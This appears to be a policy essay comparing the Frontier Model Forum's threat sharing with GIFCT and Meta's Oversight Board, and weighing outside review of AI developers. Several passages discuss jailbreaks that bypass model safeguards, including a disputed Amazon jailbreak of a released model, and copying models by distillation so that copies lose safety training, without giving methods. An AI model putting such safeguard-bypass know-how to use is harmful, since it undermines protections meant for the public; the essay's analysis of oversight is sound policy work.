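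This argument is sound for near misses and early signs of trouble. American pilots can similarly report their own mistakes in confidence. But they report to NASA, a public agency, which removes the names and publishes the reports so that everyone can learn from them, whereas the information shared through the FMF stays with the companies.

GIFCT goes further towards a joint response when it declares an incident. The FMF has announced no comparable procedure for events such as attackers starting to use one jailbreak against several models at once.

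### Why a capability is harder to check than a hash

A platform can check a file against a hash from GIFCT's database in a fraction of a second, and there is rarely any doubt about whether two files match, even if a reviewer disagrees with the label.

Some of what Frontier Model Forum members share is fairly easy to check. A company that receives the technical traces of an attacker can search its own records for them. A jailbreak is harder to check because a model may answer the same request differently each time. If a jailbreak works in one of every 20 attempts on average, a recipient who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time. The recipient would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, and someone would have to judge whether each answer was harmful.

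A report of a dangerous capability is even harder to verify. If a developer tells its rivals that its unreleased model can guide a novice through a hazardous laboratory procedure, the rivals can't run the model to check. Even if they could, they would need the same test questions, settings and tools, and a biologist to mark the answers. They would also have to work out whether a novice could have found the same help elsewhere, and nobody can safely test the whole procedure from start to finish. A common test such as SecureBio's lets each developer measure its own model in the same way, but it doesn't let one developer verify another's result.

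A dispute in June 2026 showed how widely informed readers can disagree. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how Amazon researchers found a way to bypass the safeguards of Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Amazon, an FMF member and one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials and then, at their suggestion, with the Treasury secretary. The next day the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and Anthropic took Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 offline.

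Officials saw Amazon's finding as evidence of a national security threat. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could do the same things and that it revealed no flaw in Fable's safety systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and thought the researchers had merely asked questions that defenders ask. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so her view may not be typical of experts. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and should have fixed the problem or paused access.

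Neither account suggests that Amazon used the FMF's channel. Still, any member deciding whether to disclose a flaw now knows that reporting a jailbreak whose severity is disputed can take a competitor's best product off the market within days.

AI developers are trying to agree on a scale for rating jailbreaks. Anthropic published an early draft when it restored Fable 5. It had developed the draft with the companies in Glasswing, its programme for giving selected organisations access to Mythos. In autumn 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) released its own scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores: how much capability the jailbreak gives the attacker, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily the attacker can use it and how easily someone else could discover it.

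A shared scale could have narrowed the June dispute by requiring each side to say which of the four it disagreed about. But the scale helps only if people apply it consistently, and the FMF is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The scale does not cover biological risks or dangerous capabilities that a model shows without a jailbreak.

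### Sharing information about copied models

The best-documented use of the channel is sharing information about attempts to copy models. Developers often make a cheaper version of their own product by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. The FMF calls it "adversarial distillation" when outsiders do this through covert or indirect access, often in breach of the developer's terms of use.

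OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information through the FMF to detect such copying by Chinese competitors, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The report is credible because the FMF had published a brief on adversarial distillation six weeks earlier and Meserole discussed the subject in part of his June testimony. Neither the brief nor the testimony confirms what the three companies exchanged.

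Sharing information might help developers detect someone who is copying their AI models. Copying takes a great many answers, and the copier can spread the requests over many accounts with several developers. Developers who pool their information may see a pattern where each alone may see only a busy customer. Platforms had the same difficulty with terrorist recruiters who moved between services.

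The safety argument is that the copy acquires the original's skills without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the example of a model that keeps strong coding abilities but has learned little of the original's safety training, and so could help with cyberattacks. Meserole adds that states hostile to the US could use copied models against it, and that criminals of all kinds can use such a model once it is openly released. Outside the industry, IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* gives this view some support, arguing that companies' defences are necessary but insufficient and that governments should step in.

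The commercial argument is that a copied model competes with the original, and the copier has avoided much of the cost of developing it. The FMF's definition also fits a commercial dispute rather well, because it depends largely on permission. Training on the outputs of an open model under a permissive licence counts as authorised, even though the copy may also lose the original's safeguards. A company that copied a closed model without permission and then added excellent safeguards would still be breaking the developer's terms.

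The sharing probably serves both purposes, and the safety benefit is greatest when the copied skills are dangerous. But it is weak evidence of how members would behave when safety and profit conflict. Each of the three companies loses money when someone copies its model, so each gains directly from a warning. In terms of the earlier five-firm example, each firm's return already exceeds its cost, so no firm needs to be pushed to share. By contrast, a company that reports a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model bears the embarrassment and legal risk, while its rivals get most of the benefit.

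Sharing threat information also creates a risk for customers. The FMF acknowledges that every copying method it describes also has innocent uses. A university laboratory that collects thousands of answers for a study could appear to be copying a model. Developers are allowed to use shared information to build profiles of threat actors, so one developer's mistaken suspicion might lead others to turn away the same customer. Douek raised this problem about shared databases of terrorist content, though GIFCT's members do not attach information about users to hashes.

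### The FMF compared with GIFCT

| | GIFCT | FMF |
|---|---|---|
| What members share | Hashes with labels, and alerts about attacks | Accounts of flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities |
| How a recipient checks it | Automatic matching, usually followed by human review | Searches of its own records, repeated tests or expert judgement |
| Commercial sensitivity | Low, since the material comes from terrorists and attackers | High, since it may expose a product's weakness or unreleased research |
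| Speed | Alerts within hours of an attack | No published times |
| Published statistics | Yearly counts of hashes, labels and activations | No counts of what members shared |
| Outside advisers | A committee from 2020, replaced by a new council in November 2026 | A board promised in 2023 but absent from the FMF's 2026 account of its governance |
| Power to sanction | Entry criteria and reviews of members, but no control over how they use hashes | No published penalties under the agreement |

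Some of these differences come from the subject matter and will remain whatever reforms are made. Dangerous capabilities are harder to check than video files, and developers are more protective of their own research than platforms are of terrorist propaganda.

The FMF chooses not to publish statistics on the reports its members share. GIFCT keeps its hashes secret but publishes how many there are. The FMF could likewise publish the yearly number of reports in each category, how long recipients typically took to act, and the share of reports that led to a fix. With only six members, a detailed breakdown might reveal who had sent what, but yearly totals would carry little risk and would show how often members use the channel.

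The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has also chosen to go without an advisory board. Its founders promised one "over the coming months", according to the FMF's *Our purpose*. A 2024 version of the FMF's *Our mission* still promised a global board with members from academia and civil society. By September 2026 the FMF had dropped the promise from that page, which mentioned only the executive director and the companies' operating board. Outside biosafety experts do join FMF working groups and help shape its advice on tests and safeguards, but they have no formal role in deciding what the FMF works on or judging whether it succeeds. GIFCT's old committee at least had the task of judging whether GIFCT succeeded.

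GIFCT and the FMF are closer on sanctions. GIFCT can refuse a company that fails its entry criteria, and the FMF asks applicants for a track record of safety, but neither compels members to contribute. Three FMF members are planning a standards authority that could be stricter, but its enforcement powers are still undefined, Stan reports.

### Two bodies with a wider membership

The Partnership on AI offers AI companies an alternative model to the FMF. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and its board includes people from universities and civil society as well as company representatives. It mainly publishes guidance on subjects such as AI-generated media and the release of powerful models. Including outsiders has not guaranteed them influence. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its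 corporate members' attitudes.

The Coalition for Secure AI is closer to the FMF in subject. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and others launched it in July 2024 under OASIS Open, an organisation that develops technical standards in public. It produces guidance and tools for protecting AI systems from attack, and anyone can read and use them. Outsiders can therefore judge the coalition's work, whereas they cannot judge what passes through the FMF's channel. However, a developer could hardly use such an open body to warn its rivals about an unfixed flaw.

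## How the Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions

The Oversight Board can overrule Meta, but only on individual posts. Neither GIFCT nor the FMF has an outside reviewer who can overrule a member. The Board can also advise Meta on its general rules for posts, and Meta may reject that advice as long as it replies.

### From appeal to decision

A user whose post Meta removes can take the case to the Oversight Board after appealing to Meta and losing. Meta gives the user a reference number, and the user has 15 days to submit the case. Someone who reported a post that Meta left up can appeal in the same way. Meta can also refer cases itself. Under the Oversight Board's (2025) bylaws, these should be significant and difficult, with strong arguments on each side.

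A committee of Board members picks the cases, normally within 90 days, and favours those that could guide later decisions. If Meta re-examines a post the committee has picked and admits a mistake, the Board may issue a short "summary decision" on the original error. One such decision in 2026 covered five posts that Meta had removed for containing slurs, although the users had applied the words to themselves or meant them positively, according to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

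If Meta stands by its decision, a panel of five members hears the case, including at least one from the region that the post mainly affects. The Board keeps their names secret for their safety. The panel receives the woman's statement, Meta's record of the case and its explanation of the rule. It can consult outside experts and ask Meta for more information. Meta may refuse if the panel doesn't reasonably need the information, or for technical, legal, privacy or safety reasons. Those grounds are broad, and Meta decides whether they apply.

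All five panel members must vote. The rest of the Board then reads the draft, and a majority can send the case to a new panel. The Board aims to publish its decision within 90 days of announcing the case, and an ordinary appeal can take six months. According to the Oversight Board's *How we do our work*, a rule change in February 2023 also allows it to decide urgent cases within 30 days. But the Board needs Meta's consent to start an urgent review unless Meta asked for it. Without that consent, a ruling on a post about an election a month away will probably come too late.

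### What Meta has to obey

Meta has seven days to restore or remove the post, unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context, though it has to act on them only if it judges that it has the technical and operational capacity to do so.

The panel may add recommendations, for example that Meta train its reviewers to recognise protest slogans. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days but may reject them. The deadline was 30 days when the Board issued its first decisions (Facebook, *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions*, 2021). Meta can also ask the Board for a "policy advisory opinion" on a general question, which it does not have to follow either.

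Much of what Meta does is outside the Board's jurisdiction. The bylaws exclude WhatsApp, Messenger, private messages, marketplace listings and spam, and mention appeals about groups, pages, profiles and advertisements only as a future possibility. Meta can change the rules on who may appeal, and about what, after consulting the Board and getting the trustees' consent. The Board can defend its existing powers more easily than it can gain new ones, because Meta needs the support of two-thirds of the Board's members to remove any authority its own commitments already give the Board.

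### Meta's rules and human rights law

A panel first asks whether Meta followed its own Community Standards and its stated values, such as safety, privacy and dignity. It then applies international human rights law, usually Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which permits a limit on expression only if the rule is clear, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. In the protest case, the panel would ask whether the woman could have known that her slogan broke a rule, and whether a milder step than removal, such as a warning screen, would have been enough.

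In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Board member Kenji Yoshino compares the Board's method to judicial review, with Meta's standards as the statutes and human rights law as the higher law against which the Board tests them. The comparison explains the method well but overstates the Board's power. A constitutional court can strike down a statute, whereas the Board can only restore the post and recommend that Meta change the rule. The Board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023) also makes Meta's policies and values the basis for decisions. It requires members to pay "particular attention" to human rights norms that protect free expression, which is weaker than making those norms supreme.

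Even so, human rights arguments have changed Meta's rules. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. The word caused more removals under the Community Standards than any other. The Board recommended allowing it where a post showed no signs of violence and did not praise the designated person, and Meta largely agreed. According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the number of daily posts that contained the word and drew more than 50,000 views then rose by 19.5%. The Board's data team compared periods before and after the change without a control group, so events in the Middle East may explain some of the rise. The comparison is still better evidence of an effect than GIFCT's counts of hashes, because it is at least an attempt to measure what users could say.

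### Half a million appeals

The Board received 558,235 cases in 2024, a third more than in 2023. Meta referred eight of them. The Board issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 cases. Thirty-one were summary decisions, in which Meta had already reversed its original decision. A third of the cases received came from the United States and Canada, and only 3% from sub-Saharan Africa.

By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

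Meta says it has implemented every decision, and Yoshino agrees that it has always obeyed rulings on whether to leave a post up or take it down. Both have an interest in saying so, but the claim is fairly easy to check because anyone can see whether a public post is still up. It is much harder to tell whether Meta has followed a recommendation about how it trains reviewers or designs its software.

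### What "75% implemented" means

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, write that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the Board's recommendations "either whole or in part", by the Board's own count. Social Media Today reported simply that Meta had "implemented 75%". The Board's annual report gives 74% of 317 recommendations, but that figure also includes work in progress and things that Meta says it was already doing. The report breaks the total down as of August 2025:

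| Status of the recommendation | Number | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta did it | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta did part of it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it did it or already does it, but has published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after assessing feasibility | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
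| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The first four rows add up to 243, which is 77% of 317 rather than 74%, and all seven add up to 315 rather than 317. These discrepancies are small and may have arisen because recommendations changed status between counts. The breadth of "implemented" is a bigger problem, because published information showed that Meta had fully carried out about one recommendation in five and at least partly carried out about one in three. The Board deserves credit for distinguishing recommendations that Meta has proven it carried out from those it only says it carried out. Since the previous annual report, the number of recommendations with proof of full implementation had risen by 15, and the number that Meta had omitted or reframed had risen from 16 to 26.

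Meta uses a looser measure, the share of recommendations that it has committed to implementing or exploring whether it could implement. Meta can keep that commitment by exploring a recommendation and then deciding against it. It reported 81% of 309 recommendations in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* and 80% of 326 in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*.

Meta gives each recommendation two labels, one for how much of it Meta has agreed to do and another for how far the work has progressed. A recommendation can therefore be both "implementing in part" and "complete", which means Meta has finished the part it chose to do. In an appendix covering the second half of 2025, Meta applies both of these labels to several recommendations that had not met the Board's test for completion.

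One of the Board's recommendations concerned CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to track what was spreading on Facebook until Meta closed it in 2024. The Board asked Meta to give qualified former users access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. It would consider this done when Meta supplied a list of the former users and showed that at least 75% of them had got access in that time. Meta launched a new application portal, refused to share the list on privacy grounds and marked the recommendation complete. The Board had also asked for a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could reasonably do their work with the new tool. Meta described its improvements and its conversations with users but reported no survey result, and it marked that recommendation complete too.

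Both commonly quoted tallies come from interested parties. Meta wants to look responsive and the Board wants to look effective, so a count by an outside researcher would be useful, even though the Board asks Meta for proof. The researcher would also have to consider what Meta would have done anyway. The Board's best-known success is the labelling of AI-generated content, which Meta began in May 2024 after a decision about an altered video of President Biden. But TikTok and YouTube introduced similar labels around the same time without an oversight board. The Board may well have influenced the timing and design of Meta's labels, but Meta would probably have introduced some version of them without it.

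### Trump, cross-check and Hun Sen

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and later referred the case to the Board. In May the Board ruled that Facebook had been right to suspend him but wrong to do so indefinitely, because no such penalty existed in its rules. It gave the company six months to choose a proportionate penalty and explain it. Facebook took one month to write new rules for public figures who break its standards during civil unrest and set Trump's suspension at two years.

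After the Board refused to make a difficult decision for Facebook, the company published a rule where it had previously improvised. The Board got much less from Facebook on product design. It could decide whether Trump's suspension was fair, but it could not make the company disclose how far its software had amplified him. Facebook declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, including one about how its news feed had affected the visibility of Trump's posts.

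During the Trump case, the Board also asked Facebook about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by selected users extra review before Facebook removed them. Facebook replied that it used the programme for only a small number of decisions. In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal*, using leaked documents, reported that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million people in 2020. The Board said Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and Facebook asked the Board for an advisory opinion on the programme.

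In that opinion, published in December 2022 with 32 recommendations, the Board concluded that Meta had built cross-check more to serve its business interests than to protect human rights. Rule-breaking posts by privileged users could stay up for days while they waited for review. Meta agreed to carry out 11 of the proposals in full and 15 in part. It rejected five, including one to publicly mark which politicians and businesses received special treatment. The episode is good evidence that the Board can respond to a scandal with a detailed public account and a list of reforms, but not that it can uncover one, since Facebook had given it a misleading answer and the accurate information came from a whistleblower.

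The third case tested whether Meta would obey a ruling that could harm its interests. In January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened in a speech on Facebook to have his opponents beaten. Meta left the video up because it considered the speech newsworthy. In June the Board ordered Meta to remove it and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Yoshino recalls that members waited anxiously, because Hun Sen could have responded by expelling Facebook or shutting down the country's internet. Cambodia's government banned 22 Board members from the country, but Meta still took the video down.

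By then nearly six months had passed since the speech, and Cambodia was less than four weeks from an election. The suspension would have mattered more, but it was only a recommendation, and Meta rejected it in August. Meta said that a suspension did not fit its policies, including the rules for public figures it had written after the Trump case. Meta thus accepted a ruling it disagreed with, at some risk to its business in Cambodia, but refused the suspension, which would have cut Hun Sen off from his audience.

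### The January 2025 overhaul

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Trump returned to the presidency, Meta announced its biggest change of policy since creating the Board. It ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate short corrections to posts. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech about subjects such as immigration and gender, and cut back automated enforcement against less serious violations.

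Meta did not consult the Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US*. The charter does not require Meta to seek advice before it rewrites its policies. The Board initially welcomed the plan to revise fact-checking. In April 2025 it was more critical, saying that Meta had acted hastily, departed from its usual procedure and published no prior assessment of the effects on human rights. It also ordered Meta to remove three posts that had supported anti-immigrant riots in Britain the previous summer.

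In its riot decision, the Board recommended that Meta keep comparing Community Notes with professional fact-checking for speed, accuracy and volume. At the end of 2025 Meta was still "assessing feasibility". The Board survived the change in politics, and Meta later gave it enough money to operate through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). But the Board had no say in the decisions that mattered most during that change, and could only respond to them afterwards.

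### The Community Notes opinion

Ten months after the overhaul, Meta asked the Board which countries it should leave out if it took Community Notes abroad. It did not ask whether the notes worked, or whether they were better than fact-checkers. It gave the Board a few high-level figures in confidence, such as how many notes users had written and how many Meta had published. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* says that its members therefore could not analyse how well the programme performed.

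The opinion, published in March 2026, is still fairly useful. The system publishes a note only if enough people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. The Board pointed out that this can fail where armed groups or governments control large numbers of accounts, and where a society is divided along several lines at once, such as religion, language and caste. A note that two majority groups like may be false or harmful to a minority. The Board advised Meta to leave out countries in crisis or protracted conflict, countries with a history of large disinformation networks, and countries where people face persistent obstacles to getting online. It also recommended leaving repressive countries out of the first stage until Meta could show that it protects note writers' privacy. The Board had "serious doubts" that the system could deal with harmful misinformation, because of long delays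 and the small number of published notes.

The Board asked Meta to report every six months on its criteria and how it applied them to each country. In its *Community Notes PAO*, last updated in June, Meta marked this request as "implementing in part" and promised to share "any criteria we consider". In September, Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) responded that it had not yet received the first report and that some of these countries had the risks it had described. But it credited Meta for testing before a wider launch, as the Board had advised.

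Meta was also considering phasing out professional fact-checking and wanted Community Notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta had told the Board that the two programmes served different purposes. The Board urged it not to replace one with the other, since users who write notes often rely on fact-checkers' work. Meta had asked only about countries, so it received expert advice on how to expand Community Notes without asking the Board to decide whether it should.

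### Account bans and two election errors

Users have long complained that Meta bans accounts without a clear explanation. In December 2025 the Board announced a 2026 pilot to review decisions to remove or restrict accounts, as Particle.news' *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years* reports. Meta referred the first case, which was the Board's first review of how Meta permanently disables accounts; the earlier Trump case had concerned a suspension. In its June 2026 decision, the Board raised "due process concerns" about how Meta handles bans, as Bell (2026) reports in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

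The pilot significantly extends the Board's work, because losing an account usually harms a person more than losing a post. It still depends on Meta's cooperation, and users do not yet have a general right to bring such cases.

Events in October 2026 showed the limits of what the Board could settle. Meta wrongly took action against the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, shortly before the US midterm elections. In Brazil, it restricted the advertising accounts of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election, under its rules against fraud. The Oversight Board (2026) said it was unclear why cross-check had not covered the No Kings accounts. Nearly four years after the Board's opinion on cross-check, the programme had failed to protect the kind of civic group that the Board thought it should protect.

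The Board also asked Meta again to publish measures of how well its election efforts work, a request it first made after Brazil's 2022 election. Meta publishes totals, such as how many accounts it has removed, but these do not show how often it makes mistakes or what it misses.

### The case against the Board, and for it

Critics often say that the Board hears too few cases to matter. It offers almost no remedy to the ordinary user, whose chance of a decision is about one in 8,600. One alternative is Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms under the DSA. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), and more than half were eligible for review. Unlike the Board's rulings, however, its decisions do not bind the platforms.

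Kate Klonick, a legal scholar who studied the Board's creation from inside Facebook, calls the objection about numbers misguided. She told the same podcast that many of the cases involve plain errors that Meta is happy to correct, and that the recommendations have been surprisingly valuable. Yoshino agrees that the recommendations have had more impact than the rulings. This answers the objection well, but it makes the Board's binding power look less important. If most of the Board's influence comes through advice, most of it depends on Meta's willingness to follow that advice.

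The criticism that the Board cannot rule on ranking or product design is harder to answer. The charter lets the Board decide whether a post stays up or needs a warning screen, but not how many people Meta's software shows it to. This is a large gap, because that software chooses what billions of people see. The Board can recommend product changes, as it did with Community Notes, but it needs information to do that well. Meta withheld answers about its news feed in 2021 and supplied only limited data in 2026.

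Another worry is that the Board makes Meta look more accountable than it is. Yoshino shared this worry, and says he asked repeatedly before joining whether the rulings would bind Meta, because he did not want to be a "heat shield" for the company. Turner, writing for Meta, calls the Board an "industry-leading model of independent oversight", a description that benefits Meta. Klonick reports that senior people at Meta who once opposed the Board now like it, partly because it does difficult thinking for the policy team. That helps explain why Meta keeps paying for the Board, but it may also mean that the Board does not challenge the company very much.

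The Board's defenders point to the information that is now public. Before 2020, Facebook seldom explained a decision about an individual post in any detail. The Board has since published more than 200 reasoned decisions, and Meta must respond publicly to its recommendations, even those it rejects. Meta printed the Board's test for completing the CrowdTangle recommendation above its own reply, so outsiders can see that Meta called the recommendation complete without meeting that test. GIFCT and the FMF publish nothing comparable about individual members. The Board has also openly criticised Meta, including twice in the autumn of 2026, even though Meta funds it. It would be unlikely to do this if it existed only to shield Meta from criticism.

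## Outside review of AI companies

No leading AI developer has an outside panel like Meta's Oversight Board, which publishes binding decisions about the company's conduct. Several of the board's members think AI developers should create one, and they have some encouragement from inside the industry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Most of the essay is about legislation, but one short passage describes Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a check on the company's power and calls on the industry to explore mechanisms that "go further".

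Yoshino and Lemos replied in July by describing what going further would involve. They want overseers who control their own membership and whose decisions bind the company. The overseers would apply standards that the company cannot change when they become inconvenient, such as a published charter or international human rights law, and would publish their reasons. At a minimum, the body would need irrevocable funding, members from around the world on fixed, staggered terms, and a defined remit with a duty to act. The company could remove a member only for cause, and would have to respond publicly to advice as well as to binding decisions. The Oversight Board itself falls a little short, because Meta decides whether to keep funding it after 2028.

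Two other Board members had already made a narrower case about what chatbots tell their users. Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations*, point out that Meta's use policy for its AI was just over three pages long, while its rules on posts filled roughly 80. They want users to be able to object to a false or harmful answer, get a reply and, in severe cases, reach a human. Nossel has also criticised the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models, arguing that nothing enforces it and that it does not recognise users' rights.

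Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, by a founding member of the Board, adds that an AI body should issue guidance before harm occurs instead of waiting for cases, and that an industry-wide fund should pay for it. All of these advocates have served on the Board, so they have some interest in seeing other companies copy it, but they also know its weaknesses well.

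### Why other platforms did not join

Yoshino described one of those weaknesses on the podcast with Frazier and colleagues. The Board hoped to review other companies' decisions too, but Yoshino approached contacts at several of them without success. He thinks they distrusted a body that Meta had created, worried about confidentiality and did not want to give a competitor the credit. Some also told him that they loved the Board's opinions and could read them for free. The Board's commitment to openness made this free-riding possible.

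Yoshino expects the same to happen if, for example, Anthropic invites its rivals to join its own structure. Each company would then need a separate board. He would prefer that several companies fund the work from the start, and that there be more than one body so that none has too much authority. Klonick added that people at TikTok and YouTube had considered oversight boards but saw no need for them, because their reputations were not suffering as Meta's was. Yoshino fears that AI companies will also wait for a crisis.

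### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust is the most ambitious arrangement any AI developer has made for itself. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Anthropic) describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove directors. Under the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trustees would at first choose one director out of five, and the number would rise in stages to a majority. They can now choose four out of seven.

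In practice the majority has been less secure. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie. Yoshino and Lemos wrote in July that the trust's directors held a majority, but this was true only if the vacant seat was counted.

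The trust also does poorly on much of their list. Trustees serve one-year terms, which Frazier considers an odd incentive for a body meant to think about the long term. Anthropic says existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". The trustees don't publish reasoned decisions, and by early October Anthropic had not published the agreement that governs them.

Shareholders have also had a way to bypass the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes statements that a supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The LessWrong post reports finding no such override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and concludes that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

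Since Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026, its seven founders have held 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, enough to elect the three directors the trust does not choose. If the old override survives and counts those votes, no supermajority can form without the founders. That would protect the trust from outside investors but make it more dependent on the founders, whom it is supposed to check.

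The board also gained a check on the trust. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, one of the four directors chosen by the trust is a "designated" director. If the trust names that person, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The check covers only one seat, but without that seat the trust would choose only three of the seven directors.

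None of this lets the trustees make decisions about a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the company's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They receive advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and could then try to act through the directors. It is unclear whether even the directors decide on releases. Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on such a question.

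### OpenAI's committee and Google's council

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. OpenAI accepted this power in a memorandum with California's attorney general in October 2025. Under the company's safety framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

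The committee is still not an outside reviewer in Yoshino and Lemos's sense. Its decisions are not public, and the foundation controls the company and owns 26% of it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

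OpenAI's history also shows how a formal power can fail. Its board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, but employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the episode is weak evidence of how directors would handle a dangerous model. But it suggests that Anthropic's employee vote may not be a neutral tiebreaker, since OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive.

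Google's attempt at outside review was much weaker. In March 2019 it announced an eight-member council of outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI, with four meetings planned for that year. According to press reports, more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. Fixed terms would have made it harder for Google to dissolve the council, but they would not have settled the dispute about who belonged on it.

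### A release decision under the Board's procedure

The Oversight Board reviews individual, existing posts, which anyone on the panel can read and Meta can restore or remove. To see how much this matters, suppose an AI developer plans to release a model in three weeks. Its tests suggest the model could help moderately skilled attackers break into company networks, and its safety staff disagree about whether the safeguards are good enough. The developer has agreed to obey a panel that follows the Board's rules.

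The case might never reach the panel. Users bring most of the Board's cases, but before a release no user has lost anything, and only employees know about the problem. The developer would have to refer its own case unless the rules gave staff the right to refer it.

If it did, the panel would be too slow. An ordinary Board case can take six months, and even an urgent one can take 30 days, which is nine days too long here. The developer could promise to wait for the ruling, but a long review would then cost it sales even if the panel approved the model, because rivals would be selling theirs in the meantime.

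An outside panel would need the test results, details of the safeguards and probably access to the model. To withhold these, an AI developer could cite in good faith most of the grounds on which Meta may withhold information from its Oversight Board. Publishing the panel's reasons would also be difficult, because explaining exactly which attacks got past the safeguards would help attackers, while leaving this out would make the opinion hard for anyone else to assess.

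The Board's rule that a panel must include someone from the affected region makes sense for judging a disputed slogan, but it helps little in reviewing a model released worldwide. A panel reviewing a model would need security engineers who could repeat the tests, and even they might disagree, as informed readers did about Amazon's report on Fable 5.

The panel would also need a standard. Human rights law offers a developed test for limits on speech, but not for how much help an AI model may give a hacker. The panel could apply the developer's own safety framework, but the developer can rewrite it. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic largely dropped its commitment not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

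The remedy is the biggest problem. If Meta wrongly removes a post, it can restore it, usually with little harm done. If the panel rules against a model after its release, the developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but that doesn't undo any attacks made in the meantime. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, other people have copies and an order to withdraw it would have almost no effect. A binding decision would therefore have to come before the release, when the panel knows least about how people will use the model.

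Training choices and safety thresholds fit the procedure even less well. A developer makes thousands of training decisions over many months, and there may be no single decision to appeal. A threshold is a general rule, and the Board can only advise on those. If an AI company copied the Board exactly, its panel would have binding power only over the company's least important decisions.

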